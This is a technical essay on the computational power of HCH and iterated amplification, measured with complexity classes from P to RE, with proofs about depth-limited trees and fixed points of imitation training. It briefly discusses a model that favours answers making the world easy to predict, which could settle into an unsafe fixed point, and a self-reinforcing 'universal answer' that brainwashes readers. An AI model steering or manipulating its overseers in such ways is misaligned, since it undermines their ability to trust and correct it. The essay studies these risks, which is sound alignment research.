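# The computational power of HCH and its comparison with complexity classes

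## The HCH tree and the complexity classes used to measure it

HCH is an idealized procedure for answering questions. A person receives a question and, before answering, may ask copies of themselves further questions. Those copies may consult copies of their own, and so on, forming a tree. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), described the procedure in January 2016 and named it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build such a tree out of people, but theoretical computer scientists can use complexity classes to describe what it could solve if it existed. These classes sort problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

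*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person asked which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person asks one copy of themselves to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and another to look for risks. The copy comparing costs asks further copies about construction, upkeep and disruption from the building work, and the copy asked about construction has someone look up what comparable projects cost. Eventually the questions are small enough for a copy to answer directly. Each person then combines the answers they asked for and passes the result up, until the person at the top can pick a design. Some copy has to do some of the work, because if every copy passed on its question unchanged, the chain would never end and there would be no answer.

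Researchers write H for the person and call each consultation of H a node. The number of nodes grows fast. If every H asks ten sub-questions and the tree has ten levels, it contains more than a billion nodes.

Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, a training method in which H answers questions with the help of several copies of a model M, and M then learns to reproduce the answers. Over repeated rounds, M becomes a better helper and, if all goes well, eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

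### An ideal of judgment and a model of computation

People use HCH for two different purposes, and arguments about it go wrong when they switch between them. The essay *Epistemology of HCH* traces the idea to an earlier post in which Christiano tried to define a person's considered judgment about a question as the answer they would give after a few days of work with an oracle (a black box that answers queries) that returns their considered judgment on any other question. Here HCH is an ideal, and the test is whether it matches intuitions about good judgment, for example that such a judgment should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information.

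The other use treats HCH as an abstract model of computation. Someone writes a procedure for H to follow and asks which problems the whole tree solves and what computational resources it needs.

Joe Collman argued that when the stakes are high, a judge who cares about the world may reward important but irrelevant information in a debate between AI systems. The essay extends this worry to HCH, where an altruistic H who is asked something trivial might answer a more important question instead. This is a problem if HCH is meant as an ideal of judgment, since an enlightened answer to a question should at least answer it. The problem does not arise when HCH is used as a model of computation, because H then follows the written procedure without judging what matters. Theorems about the power of HCH use it in this way. They would hold even if H had no judgment, so they cannot establish that the tree's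 answers are wise.

### Replacing the person with an algorithm

A person is not a mathematical object, so nobody can prove much about a tree of people. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) dealt with the same problem in a different scheme, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It replaced the "fuzzy" human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, also called H, and gave the AI models unlimited computing power. The scheme is then limited only by the supervision H can provide, and one can ask exactly which problems it solves. The same step works for HCH, where H becomes a polynomial-time algorithm that may put questions to other nodes. H's running time includes writing each question and reading the reply, but not the work done by the nodes below it.

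An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a question of n symbols is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about n² steps. Looking for the factors of an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes exponentially many steps in n, so it is not a polynomial-time algorithm.

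In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson gives reasons for drawing the line between polynomial and exponential time. Which side a problem falls on hardly ever depends on details such as how one encodes the input. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine also remains polynomial, which is convenient for studying algorithms that call one another. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, but replies that real problems have so seldom behaved like this that theorists became comfortable with the convention.

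*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) assumes that H can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of polynomial-time problems, and nothing beyond. This is plainly false of actual humans. A commenter under the post objected that a person can solve small instances of very hard logic puzzles but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of the question, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention. The objection seems right, and Irving and colleagues had called their own complexity arguments "analogies only". But the polynomial-time H still represents a relation between a weak party, whose effort grows moderately as questions get longer, and another party that may be enormously stronger. The mathematics concerns how much of that strength the weak party can use.

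### The classes from P to RE

The classes sort decision problems, each of which is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as "Is this number prime?" for every number. Limiting answers to yes or no loses little, since a series of such questions can extract a longer answer piece by piece. Theorists measure time and memory using the Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and rewrite symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Time is the number of steps the machine takes, and space, or memory, is the number of cells it uses.

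P contains the decision problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a chain of friendships links two given users of a social network. A program can mark the first user's friends, then the friends of those friends, and so on, finishing quickly even on a large network.

NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof, meaning a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x) holds: there exists some x that H, given q and x, accepts. The blog Computational Complexity, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group pair by pair. Finding one is another matter, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying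 all the groups. (For the formal version the size of the group has to be part of the question. With the size fixed at 300, trying all the groups takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial, though no use to anyone.)

The polynomial hierarchy, PH, adds further quantifiers. Its second level includes problems of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where the answer is yes if there is an x such that H accepts for every y. One example is whether a given logical formula has a shorter equivalent. The answer is yes if some shorter formula x agrees with the original on every assignment y of true and false to the variables, and H can easily check agreement on any single assignment. The third level has the pattern ∃∀∃, and so on. Each level also has a counterpart with ∃ and ∀ swapped. PH is the union of all the levels, but each problem in it uses a fixed number of quantifiers, however long the question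 q is.

PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve using a polynomial number of tape cells, with no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, on a board of any size and with a limit on the number of turns. There are far too many possible games to write down, but a machine can go through them one at a time, erasing each line of play and reusing the space, so it needs only roughly as much memory as a single game takes.

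EXP allows exponential time, up to 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. One problem in EXP is whether a given program stops on a given input within t steps, where t is written in ordinary digits. A machine can solve it by running the program and counting the steps, but t can be exponentially larger than its number of digits. Aaronson compares writing down a thousand-digit number with counting to it.

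NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. A yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. One example is the problem of deciding, given a set of square tiles with coloured edges and a number N, again written in digits, whether copies of the tiles can cover an N-by-N floor so that touching edges always match in colour. A full plan of the floor would prove a yes answer, but for a thousand-digit N the plan has more squares than anyone could list.

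R contains every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some algorithm answers correctly in finite time, however long that takes. The letter comes from "recursive", an older word for decidable. One example is deciding whether a given statement about the whole numbers is true, where the statement may use addition, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists", but no multiplication of variables. Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm for this problem in 1929, and Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin later proved that any such algorithm needs more than exponential time on some statements.

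RE ("recursively enumerable") has a weaker requirement. The algorithm must halt and answer yes whenever the correct answer is yes, but it may run forever when the correct answer is no. The classic example is the problem of whether a given program ever halts. If the program does halt, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting can prove that it never will.

Limiting size can move a problem from one end of this list to the other. The problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof in a standard formal system is in RE, but the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s showed that it is not in R. If the proof must have at most n symbols, the problem is decidable, because a computer can try every candidate. Aaronson recounts that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about this version in 1956, asking whether some method avoids the exponential search.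 That question is essentially the P versus NP problem.

### Which classes are known to differ

The classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊊ R ⊊ RE

The sign ⊆ means that the class on the right contains the one on the left and might equal it, and ⊊ means that the class on the right is strictly larger. A problem in P is also in NP because the checker can ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem itself. PSPACE contains PH because a machine can run through every choice of x, y and the rest, reusing its memory each time. A machine with polynomially many cells can be in only exponentially many situations, counting the contents of the tape, the position on it and the internal state. If it returned to a situation it would loop forever, so a machine that halts must do so within exponential time, and EXP therefore contains PSPACE. R contains NEXP because a machine can try every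 exponentially long proof in turn, which takes a very long time but always ends.

P is also known to be strictly smaller than EXP. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 and which says, roughly, that sufficiently more time always lets a machine solve more problems. The proof builds a program D that disagrees with every polynomial-time program on at least one input. D takes the text of a program, of length n, and runs that program on that same text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If the program answers in that time, D gives the opposite answer; otherwise, D says yes. D needs only exponential time. If some polynomial-time program gave the same answers as D on every input, its text could be padded with comments until 2ⁿ exceeded its running time. Given the padded text, D would run the program to completion and give the opposite answer, which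 is a contradiction. The same argument with longer time limits separates NEXP from R, and a version with no time limit separates R from RE.

Hardly anything has been proved about whether neighbouring classes lower down differ. It is unknown whether P equals NP, whether P equals PSPACE, or whether PSPACE equals EXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the last two pairs must differ too, but nobody knows which. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different. Recent mathematical results from AI have not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, several of them in complexity theory, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, remarked that none brings P versus NP closer to an answer. In early December Computational Complexity still ranked P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

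If an HCH tree built from polynomial-time nodes solves every problem in EXP, it provably does more than H could do alone. If it solves every problem in PSPACE, the same conclusion depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. Irving and colleagues write that #P, the class of counting problems such as "How many primes lie below this number?", is strictly inside PSPACE. A proof of that would also have shown that P ≠ PSPACE, which was still unproved in 2018.

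### What can vary in the tree

So far HCH is a family of trees, and nothing has fixed their shape. The power of the tree depends on four choices.

Depth is the number of levels, which may be constant, grow with n, or have no limit set in advance. Calls per node is the number of sub-questions that one H asks. Message size is the length of the questions and answers passed between nodes, as a function of n. The last choice is whether messages may contain pointers, which are short references to objects that may be too large for H to read.

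Because H is assumed to run in polynomial time, it can write only polynomially many questions and read only polynomially many symbols of plain text. The number of calls per node and the size of each message are therefore polynomially bounded. The assumption does not bound the depth of the tree, because it limits only the computation inside each node.

Pointers let H refer to material that is too long to fit in a message. Suppose the question concerns a hundred-page design document and H has time to read only two pages. With a pointer, H can ask a copy about the largest risks in "document 1" without opening it, and that copy can open a page or pass the pointer on. A pointer can also refer to a copy that H consulted earlier, so that H can ask it a follow-up question.

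In weak HCH, the tree's messages are plain text short enough for H to read in full, while in strong HCH they may contain pointers to data or to earlier sub-agents. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, the procedure Christiano first described became known as "weak" HCH only after a later post extended the definition. In older discussions, "HCH" alone may refer to either version, which causes confusion where the two differ in computational power.

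### How the analogy developed

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. Their paper matches ways of training a model with complexity classes. Training a model to copy H's answers corresponds to P, and rewarding it when H approves of its answer corresponds to NP, since H then only has to recognize a good answer. Further rounds of argument and counter-argument correspond to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and debate with polynomially many rounds and perfect play corresponds to PSPACE. The paper also briefly compares debate with amplification in these terms, but doesn't work out a procedure for H.

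Later in 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues extended the analogy to recursive reward modeling, in which people judge a model's work with help from assistants they trained on narrower tasks. Each layer of assistants corresponds to one more quantifier.

In a 2020 post, Hubinger introduced a common measure for these comparisons. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class when, roughly, H has a strategy under which a perfectly trained model solves every problem in the class. The post lists several proposals by the largest class each had so far been shown to access, with separate entries for weak and strong HCH. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), revised the list, which now has five levels: P, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP and R. The entries are lower bounds, so one proposal's higher place on the list does not by itself prove that it is more powerful than another.

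Much of the later work concerns debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with a debater who breaks an easy problem into sub-problems too hard for anyone to settle, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a new quantity, the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to read. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is more sceptical of using complexity classes as the measure. It observes that research on overseeing strong AI systems usually assumes that the task lies in the polynomial hierarchy, and argues that the advantage of such systems over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the world that people have not learned. If so, the classes measure only part of a task's difficulty. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a new drug will harm the liver because nobody has the data, and the problem's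 place between P and RE would then explain little of the difficulty.

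## What it means for a model to compute the HCH answer

Nobody can run an HCH tree, so the complexity results are about a trained model M that answers in its place. They require a definition of success for M and an explanation of when M's answers match the tree's.

### The definition of "accesses"

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* supplies the definition. A proposal for training M accesses a class C if the following holds:

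For every problem in C, H has a strategy under which every optimal M answers every question correctly.

H runs in polynomial time but may consult M, and each consultation counts as a single step, however hard the question. A commenter under the post worked out that the proofs need this convention. H often does little more than copy M's reply, but it would not run in polynomial time if it also had to do M's work. M again has unlimited computing power, which matters because an HCH built from a given prediction algorithm cannot be more capable than that algorithm, as Christiano points out in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, a repost of the 2016 text).

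The strategy comes after the problem in the definition, so H may use one strategy for Go positions and another for tilings, but the same strategy has to work for Go boards of every size. The strategy has to exist, but nobody has to know it. Another commenter gave the example of an algorithm that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time, but someone has to find the proof before they can write the algorithm.

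The definition also has to cover every optimal M, because training could produce any of them. If even one gets a single question wrong, the strategy fails. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) has a similar requirement for hypothetical computers that send data into their own past. The computer's history would have to be self-consistent, but there may be several such histories, so the computer accepts an input only if every one of them leads it to accept.

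H may still be unable to check M's answer. Suppose H asks whether White can force a win from some Go position, and M answers "yes". H may have followed a strategy under which every optimal M is right about Go, but H sees only the word "yes", which a badly trained M could also produce. H has reason to believe the answer only if H also knows that M is optimal. One commenter described the definition as reducing trust in the model to trust that the model has reached the optimum. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that optimal play in debate reaches PSPACE, while a polynomial-time judge can verify answers only to problems in NP.

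### Imitation and its fixed points

To apply the definition to HCH, one needs a training objective. Hubinger uses imitative amplification, the form of iterated amplification in which M learns to imitate H's answers. Write H(q, M) for the answer H gives to q when H can consult M, and M(a | q) for the probability that M answers q with a. Training tries to make this average penalty as small as possible:

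E[ −log M( H(q, M) | q ) ]

The E stands for an average over questions q, drawn so that every question has some chance of coming up. The penalty on a question is zero if M is certain to give H's answer, and it grows without limit as the probability of that answer falls towards zero. The average can therefore be zero only if M gives H's answer with certainty on every question. Such an M is deterministic, so one can write M(q) for its answer, and

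M(q) = H(q, M) for every q.

M is then a fixed point, since H's answers after consulting M are the ones M already gives. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the operation that turns M into "H with access to M". Unrolling the equation M = "H with access to M" produces the tree, because each reply H gets from M is what H would have said to that sub-question with M's help, and so are the replies H would have used to answer it.

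We can also picture M as a lookup table with a row for every possible question. The table is finite if we limit questions and answers to, say, 10,000 characters. Suppose we give H each question, let H consult the table freely, and write H's answers into a new table. A fixed point is a table that this procedure reproduces exactly. Because there are only finitely many tables, repeating the procedure eventually produces one that has appeared before, and the tables repeat in a cycle from then on. Reaching the cycle might take an extremely long time, and it may contain more than one table, in which case none of them is a fixed point.

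### Three small cases

Suppose H answers a yes-or-no question q by putting it to M and repeating the reply. The new table then has the same answer in the row for q as the old one, whether that is "yes" or "no". Both answers have a penalty of zero, so some optimal M is wrong about q and the strategy fails. In the tree, each copy passes q down to the next and nobody ever answers it. Aaronson discusses the counterpart in time travel, a bit that goes round a loop in time without changing. The bit could consistently be 0 or 1.

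Something like this could happen with real people. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would also be a fixed point. Christiano agreed that specifying H does not determine HCH uniquely unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that no chain of sub-questions goes on forever. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and one should not count on the method to find the right one.

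Next, suppose H asks M the question q and gives the opposite answer. A table with "yes" for q leads to one with "no", which leads back to "yes", so there is no deterministic fixed point and M cannot reduce the penalty to zero. If M may answer at random, there is a fixed point where M says "yes" half the time, because H then also says "yes" half the time.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness in this way to build an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. In one example, a machine queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by replying 0 or 1 with equal probability. The time-travel version is the grandfather paradox, in which a traveller goes back to kill their own grandfather. Aaronson and Watrous explain that this has a consistent solution in which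 the traveller is born with probability one half. More generally, they explain, a deterministic rule on finitely many states may leave no single state unchanged, but it always has a cycle, and it leaves unchanged the distribution that gives every state on the cycle the same probability. Randomness therefore removes the contradiction, but a reply chosen by coin toss is not a useful answer to q.

When answers are random, the M with the lowest average penalty may no longer be a fixed point. Suppose H asks M the question q, says yes if M says no, and tosses a fair coin if M says yes. At the fixed point, M says yes with probability 2/3, and so does H. But the average penalty is slightly lower when M says yes about 63% of the time. H then says yes about 69% of the time, so M's prediction is a little off, but H's answers are more lopsided and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative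 predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction can influence what it predicts, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the expert believes after making it.

The solution is to avoid optimizing M for its effect on H. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call a prediction performatively stable if it scores best when the probabilities it brought about are held fixed. They prove that for yes-or-no events, under a scoring rule that strictly favours accuracy, such as the logarithmic score, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. Ordinary imitation roughly fits this description, because H answers some questions with the help of the current M, and M then learns to match the recorded answers. If a deterministic fixed point exists, the problem does not arise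 under either reading, because M can predict H perfectly and no distortion can lower a penalty that is already zero.

The third case adds a counter k to the question. Given (q, k) with k > 0, H asks M (q, k − 1) and gives the opposite answer. Given (q, 0), H answers yes without asking M. H negates M's reply as before, but the reply is now to a different question. M must answer yes to (q, 0) because H does so regardless of M. M must therefore answer no to (q, 1) and yes to (q, 2), and by induction each k has exactly one possible answer. The strategy works, and every optimal M answers yes exactly when k is even.

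### Making the recursion end

The argument about the counter works for any strategy that makes the recursion end. If every chain of sub-questions below q stops somewhere, H alone determines the answers at the bottom. These determine the answers one step up, and so on up to q. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the same condition for a single fixed point, which is that there are no loops or endless deferrals and each sub-question is a strict reduction of the original. According to the paper, people are unlikely to always manage this. If they do not, the fixed point that training reaches may depend on how early versions of M happened to make predictions. An early model that favoured whichever answers made the world easiest to predict could lead to a very unsafe fixed point.

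In the comments under Christiano's post, Vaniver proposed that each person pass along a number recording how far they had subdivided the question, or even the whole chain of questions so far. A copy could then notice that A depended on B, B on C, and C on A again. Richard Kennaway proposed asking only questions that are "smaller" in some well-ordered sense, but doubted that this would gain anything, since the person would have worked out the same result unaided, only more slowly. This is true, but the purpose of HCH is to provide that speed. Working alone, H would have to go through every node of the tree, and there may be exponentially many.

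The recursion must end for the tree to return an answer, but M can answer even when the recursion is endless. An example that Aaronson and Watrous take from the physicist David Deutsch can be adapted to show this. Suppose H has to find a number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 that solves some puzzle, and can easily check a proposed solution. H puts the same question to M. If M's reply x is a solution, H repeats it. Otherwise H answers x + 1, or 0 if x is the largest number, so H never repeats a wrong number. If the puzzle has a solution, every optimal M therefore gives one, even though the corresponding tree is an endless chain in which every copy asks the next one the same question.

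So a strategy can satisfy the definition of "accesses" even when there is no HCH answer for M to compute. Hubinger's proofs for HCH do not rely on such strategies. In them, H follows a computation that always halts, so M's answer is the same as the tree's. A result is about the power of the tree only if H's strategy makes the recursion end.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) build this requirement into their definition of an answer in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They study language models that call themselves on subtasks, with a fresh context for each call, and define the result as a least fixed point. In terms of the lookup table, every row starts blank. In each round, H runs on every question using the current table, and its answer fills that question's row if H finishes without needing a blank row. H cannot see that a row is blank, so it cannot use the blank as a reply. Filled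 rows never change, and the least fixed point is the table that this process builds up.

With the counter, the row for (q, 0) fills in the first round, the row for (q, 1) in the second, and so on. If H repeats or negates M's reply to the same question, the row stays blank forever and the call has no value. The row for Deutsch's puzzle stays blank too. Any deterministic fixed point in Hubinger's sense agrees with the least fixed point wherever the least one has an answer, which again shows that M's answer is determined when the recursion ends. The two definitions differ on the blank rows, which Yang and colleagues leave undefined but M must fill with something. What M puts there does no harm as long as H never needs those rows to answer the question at hand.

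### Lower and upper bounds

Proving that HCH accesses a class gives a lower bound on its power. To do this, one takes an arbitrary problem in the class, describes a strategy for H, and shows that every optimal M answers correctly. An upper bound must cover every strategy H could follow. One usually proves it by giving an algorithm that computes M's answers for any such strategy and showing that the algorithm stays within the class. Both bounds are easy to prove if H never consults M, because an optimal M is then a copy of H and can solve exactly the problems in P.

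Aaronson and Watrous needed two proofs to show that an ordinary computer with a loop in time has exactly the power of PSPACE. For the lower bound, they take any computation that uses polynomial memory and arrange the loop so that the only consistent history runs through that computation and carries its result. They add a clock to the computation to rule out stray loops, as the counter does above. For the upper bound, they show that a machine with polynomial memory can always find a consistent history by applying the loop's rule so many times that it must have entered a cycle.

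Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so the list could change. The original post placed weak HCH at PSPACE, and a commenter then sketched a strategy that reaches EXP. This doesn't contradict the first proof, which hadn't ruled out a better strategy. Yang and colleagues do prove an upper bound for their recursive systems. They limit how many symbols each call may hold, which makes the table finite, and then compute the least fixed point by filling in the rows in rounds until nothing changes.

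## Trees of limited depth: from P to PSPACE

A limit on depth makes the recursion end, so every optimal M gives the tree's answer, whatever strategy H follows. HCH solves exactly the problems in P if the number of levels is fixed, and exactly those in PSPACE if the number of levels can grow polynomially with n, the length of the original question.

H can enforce the limit with a counter like the one described earlier, but one that records how many levels are left. Savitch and Stimson (1976) used such a counter in *Time bounded random access machines with parallel processing*, a study of computers that call copies of themselves. Their model is very close to HCH, since every copy runs the same program, may call further copies, and returns its result to the copy that called it.

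The running time of the nodes also needs a limit, so we assume that every node runs for at most p(n) steps, where p is a single polynomial and n is the length of the original question. No message can then be longer than p(n), and no H can ask more than p(n) sub-questions. Requiring only that each H run in time polynomial in the length of the question it receives would be too weak, because the questions could grow from level to level. If every H wrote sub-questions as long as the square of its own question's length, a question of 100 symbols would lead, ten levels down, to one of 100¹⁰²⁴ symbols.

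### A fixed number of levels

Suppose the tree has d levels, where d doesn't depend on the length of the question, and each H asks b sub-questions. The tree then has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ nodes, which is fewer than bᵈ if b is at least 2. With four levels and 100 calls per node, there are 1,010,101 nodes. Since b is at most p(n) and each node takes at most p(n) steps, the nodes together take at most p(n)ᵈ⁺¹ steps, which is polynomial because d is fixed. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate every node in turn in polynomial time, so the tree solves only problems in P. It can solve all of them, since the H at the top could do so alone.

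If each H has time for n² steps, a tree of four levels can take about n⁸ steps in total. This might be a large gain for a real person with a fixed amount of time, but it doesn't change the complexity class, because n⁸ is also a polynomial.

Unless P equals NP, a fixed number of levels is not enough even for NP, although problems in NP need only one quantifier. The x in ∃x H(q, x) can be any string of polynomial length, and H can ask about only polynomially many of these exponentially many strings. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about choosing the best holiday destination when H can only compare places in pairs. HCH has to split the list in half, ask for the best place in each half and compare the two winners. This takes ten levels for 1,000 places and n levels for 2ⁿ places.

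Yang and colleagues, by contrast, find that constant depth is enough for PSPACE when language models call themselves. They limit how much text each call may hold, but not how long it may run. In their construction, an inner call simulates part of a long computation and returns a summary of the machine's memory. The outer call then starts a new inner call from that summary, and can repeat this exponentially many times. An H that runs in polynomial time cannot make so many calls, so the result for constant-depth HCH depends on the limit on H's time as well as on the number of levels.

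### Solving quantified Boolean formulas

With polynomially many levels, HCH can search through exponentially many possibilities. The usual way to show that this is enough for PSPACE is to have HCH solve the true quantified Boolean formulas problem (TQBF).

A quantified Boolean formula starts with a quantifier for each of its variables, followed by an expression that joins the variables with "and", "or" and "not". Each variable is either true or false, so a quantifier covers only two cases. Since every variable has a quantifier, the whole formula is either true or false, and TQBF is the problem of deciding which.

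H can follow this strategy:

1. If the formula has no quantifiers left, work out whether it is true and report the result.
2. Otherwise, remove the first quantifier and write two versions of the rest, one with its variable set to false and one with it set to true. Ask one copy about each version.
3. If the quantifier was ∃, answer "true" when at least one reply is "true". If it was ∀, answer "true" only when both are.

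For example, take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z).

The top node fixes x both ways, the two nodes below it fix y, and the four below those fix z. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes. The eight at the bottom are the leaves, where no variables remain and H only has to evaluate the expression:

| x | y | z | x or y | not y or z | Leaf's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
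| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | true | true | true | true | true |

Each node just above the leaves checks whether some value of z makes the formula true. When x and y are both false, neither value does, so that node answers "false". The nodes for the other three combinations of x and y answer "true".

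The node for x = false therefore receives "false" for y = false and "true" for y = true. The formula requires both to be true, so this node answers "false". The node for x = true receives "true" twice and answers "true". The top node needs only one "true", so the formula is true. If the formula had begun with ∀x instead, the leaves would have given the same eight answers, but the top node would have answered "false".

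The recursion ends when no quantifiers remain, so every optimal M gives the tree's answer. That answer is correct because H combines the replies as the quantifiers require. The sub-questions are no longer than the original formula, and a formula with v variables needs only v + 1 levels.

Solving TQBF is enough to solve every problem in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any question from such a problem into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. H at the top translates the question and asks a copy whether the formula is true.

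The translation has to describe a machine that uses polynomially many cells but may run for 2ᵐ steps, where m is a polynomial in n. The formula does this through the midpoint of the computation, since a separate part for each step would make it far too long. The machine gets from situation s to situation t in 2ᵐ steps exactly when there is a situation c such that it gets from s to c in 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps and from c to t in another 2ᵐ⁻¹. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length in every round, so a universal quantifier covers them with a single condition: there is a c such that, for both pairs (u, v) = (s, c) and (u, v) = (c, t), the machine gets from u to v in 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps. After m rounds of halving, only single steps remain, and each round has added only polynomially many variables. Savitch and Stimson use the same idea directly in their machines, where one copy guesses the midpoint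 and gives the two halves to two further copies.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives a different proof that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. Each copy carries out one step of the machine and asks the next copy to continue from the new contents of the tape. This is simpler than the TQBF strategy, but it needs one level for each of the machine's steps, of which there may be exponentially many. The TQBF strategy needs only polynomially many levels because it branches.

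### Evaluating the tree with little memory

Trees of polynomial depth solve nothing beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out the tree's answer, whatever strategy H follows. The machine simulates the nodes one at a time, depth-first. It runs H on the original question until H asks a sub-question, then pauses that run and starts a new run of H on the sub-question, which may ask its own. When a run finishes, the machine passes its answer to the run that asked for it, erases the rest of the finished run, and resumes the earlier one. H may wait for one reply before choosing its next question, since the machine handles the questions in order.

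At any moment, the machine has to store only the run in progress and the runs waiting for a reply. They all lie on a single path down from the top, so there are never more of them than the tree has levels. A run of at most p(n) steps can't fill more than roughly p(n) cells with its question, its notes and the replies it has received. If the tree has D(n) levels, the machine therefore needs memory of about

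D(n) × p(n),

which is polynomial if D(n) is. Savitch and Stimson prove the same bound for their machines, as the storage for one call multiplied by the depth.

In the formula with 15 nodes, suppose the machine has reached the leaf where x is false, y is true and z is false. Four runs are open: the top node, the node for x = false, the node below it for y = true, and the leaf itself. The machine has finished the three nodes on the y = false side and keeps only their final result, "false". It has not started on the seven nodes where x is true.

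So HCH with polynomially many levels solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues assign this class to both amplification and debate, and describe it as polynomial-depth recursion. The result is also close to a textbook theorem about alternating Turing machines, which branch as they run and combine the branches' outcomes with "or" or "and", much as H does with TQBF. *Complexity Theory Lecture 17* (Obiedkov, 2025) uses a depth-first search to show that such machines, given polynomial time, solve only problems in PSPACE.

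Depth times message size is an upper bound on the memory needed, and a better algorithm can often use less. Goldreich (2024), in *On the Cook-Mertz Tree Evaluation procedure*, considers binary trees of height h whose nodes each combine two replies of ℓ bits into one. The straightforward method needs memory proportional to h × ℓ, because it stores the left reply at each level while working on the right one. The algorithm in Cook and Mertz's *Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)* avoids this by adding the replies to memory that already holds other data, combining several such sums to recover the result, and then subtracting the replies. According to Goldreich, the memory can then be proportional to ℓ + h log ℓ. Ignoring constant factors, for h = ℓ = 1,000 that is about 11,000 bits instead of a million.

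The algorithm saves memory but takes longer, because it evaluates the same branches repeatedly. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gave the first algorithm that uses nearly as little memory and runs in time polynomial in the length of a full description of the tree, though that length is exponential in h. Neither algorithm changes the class that HCH reaches, because the product of depth and message size was already polynomial.

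### Counting by halves

H can also add the replies instead of combining them with "or" and "and". To count the primes below 2ⁿ, H splits the range in the middle, asks one copy about each half, and adds the two counts. Each copy does the same with its half. When only one number is left, H tests whether it is prime, which takes polynomial time, and replies 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For the numbers below 16, the lower half contains the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the upper half contains 11 and 13, so the top node adds 4 and 2.

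There are 2ⁿ numbers to test, but the tree has only n + 1 levels, and no count needs more than n + 1 binary digits. Irving and colleagues cite a faster algorithm for counting primes, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, but the tree's method works for any collection whose members H can recognize. In the tree for the formula above, H would count the satisfying assignments by scoring each "true" leaf as 1 and adding at every node, for a total of 4.

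Christiano and colleagues trained a model on a small version of this task. They gave it a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and asked for the sum over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either digit. In place of a person, they used a hand-written algorithm for H, which filled in the first star with 0 and then with 1, asked the model about both patterns, and added the answers. The model learned the task almost as quickly as one trained on the correct sums, and training required about 10,000 calls to the hand-written algorithm. A pattern of six stars has a tree of only 127 nodes, so the experiment is evidence that training can replace a small tree, but it provides little evidence about trees with exponentially many nodes.

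### How much work the tree does

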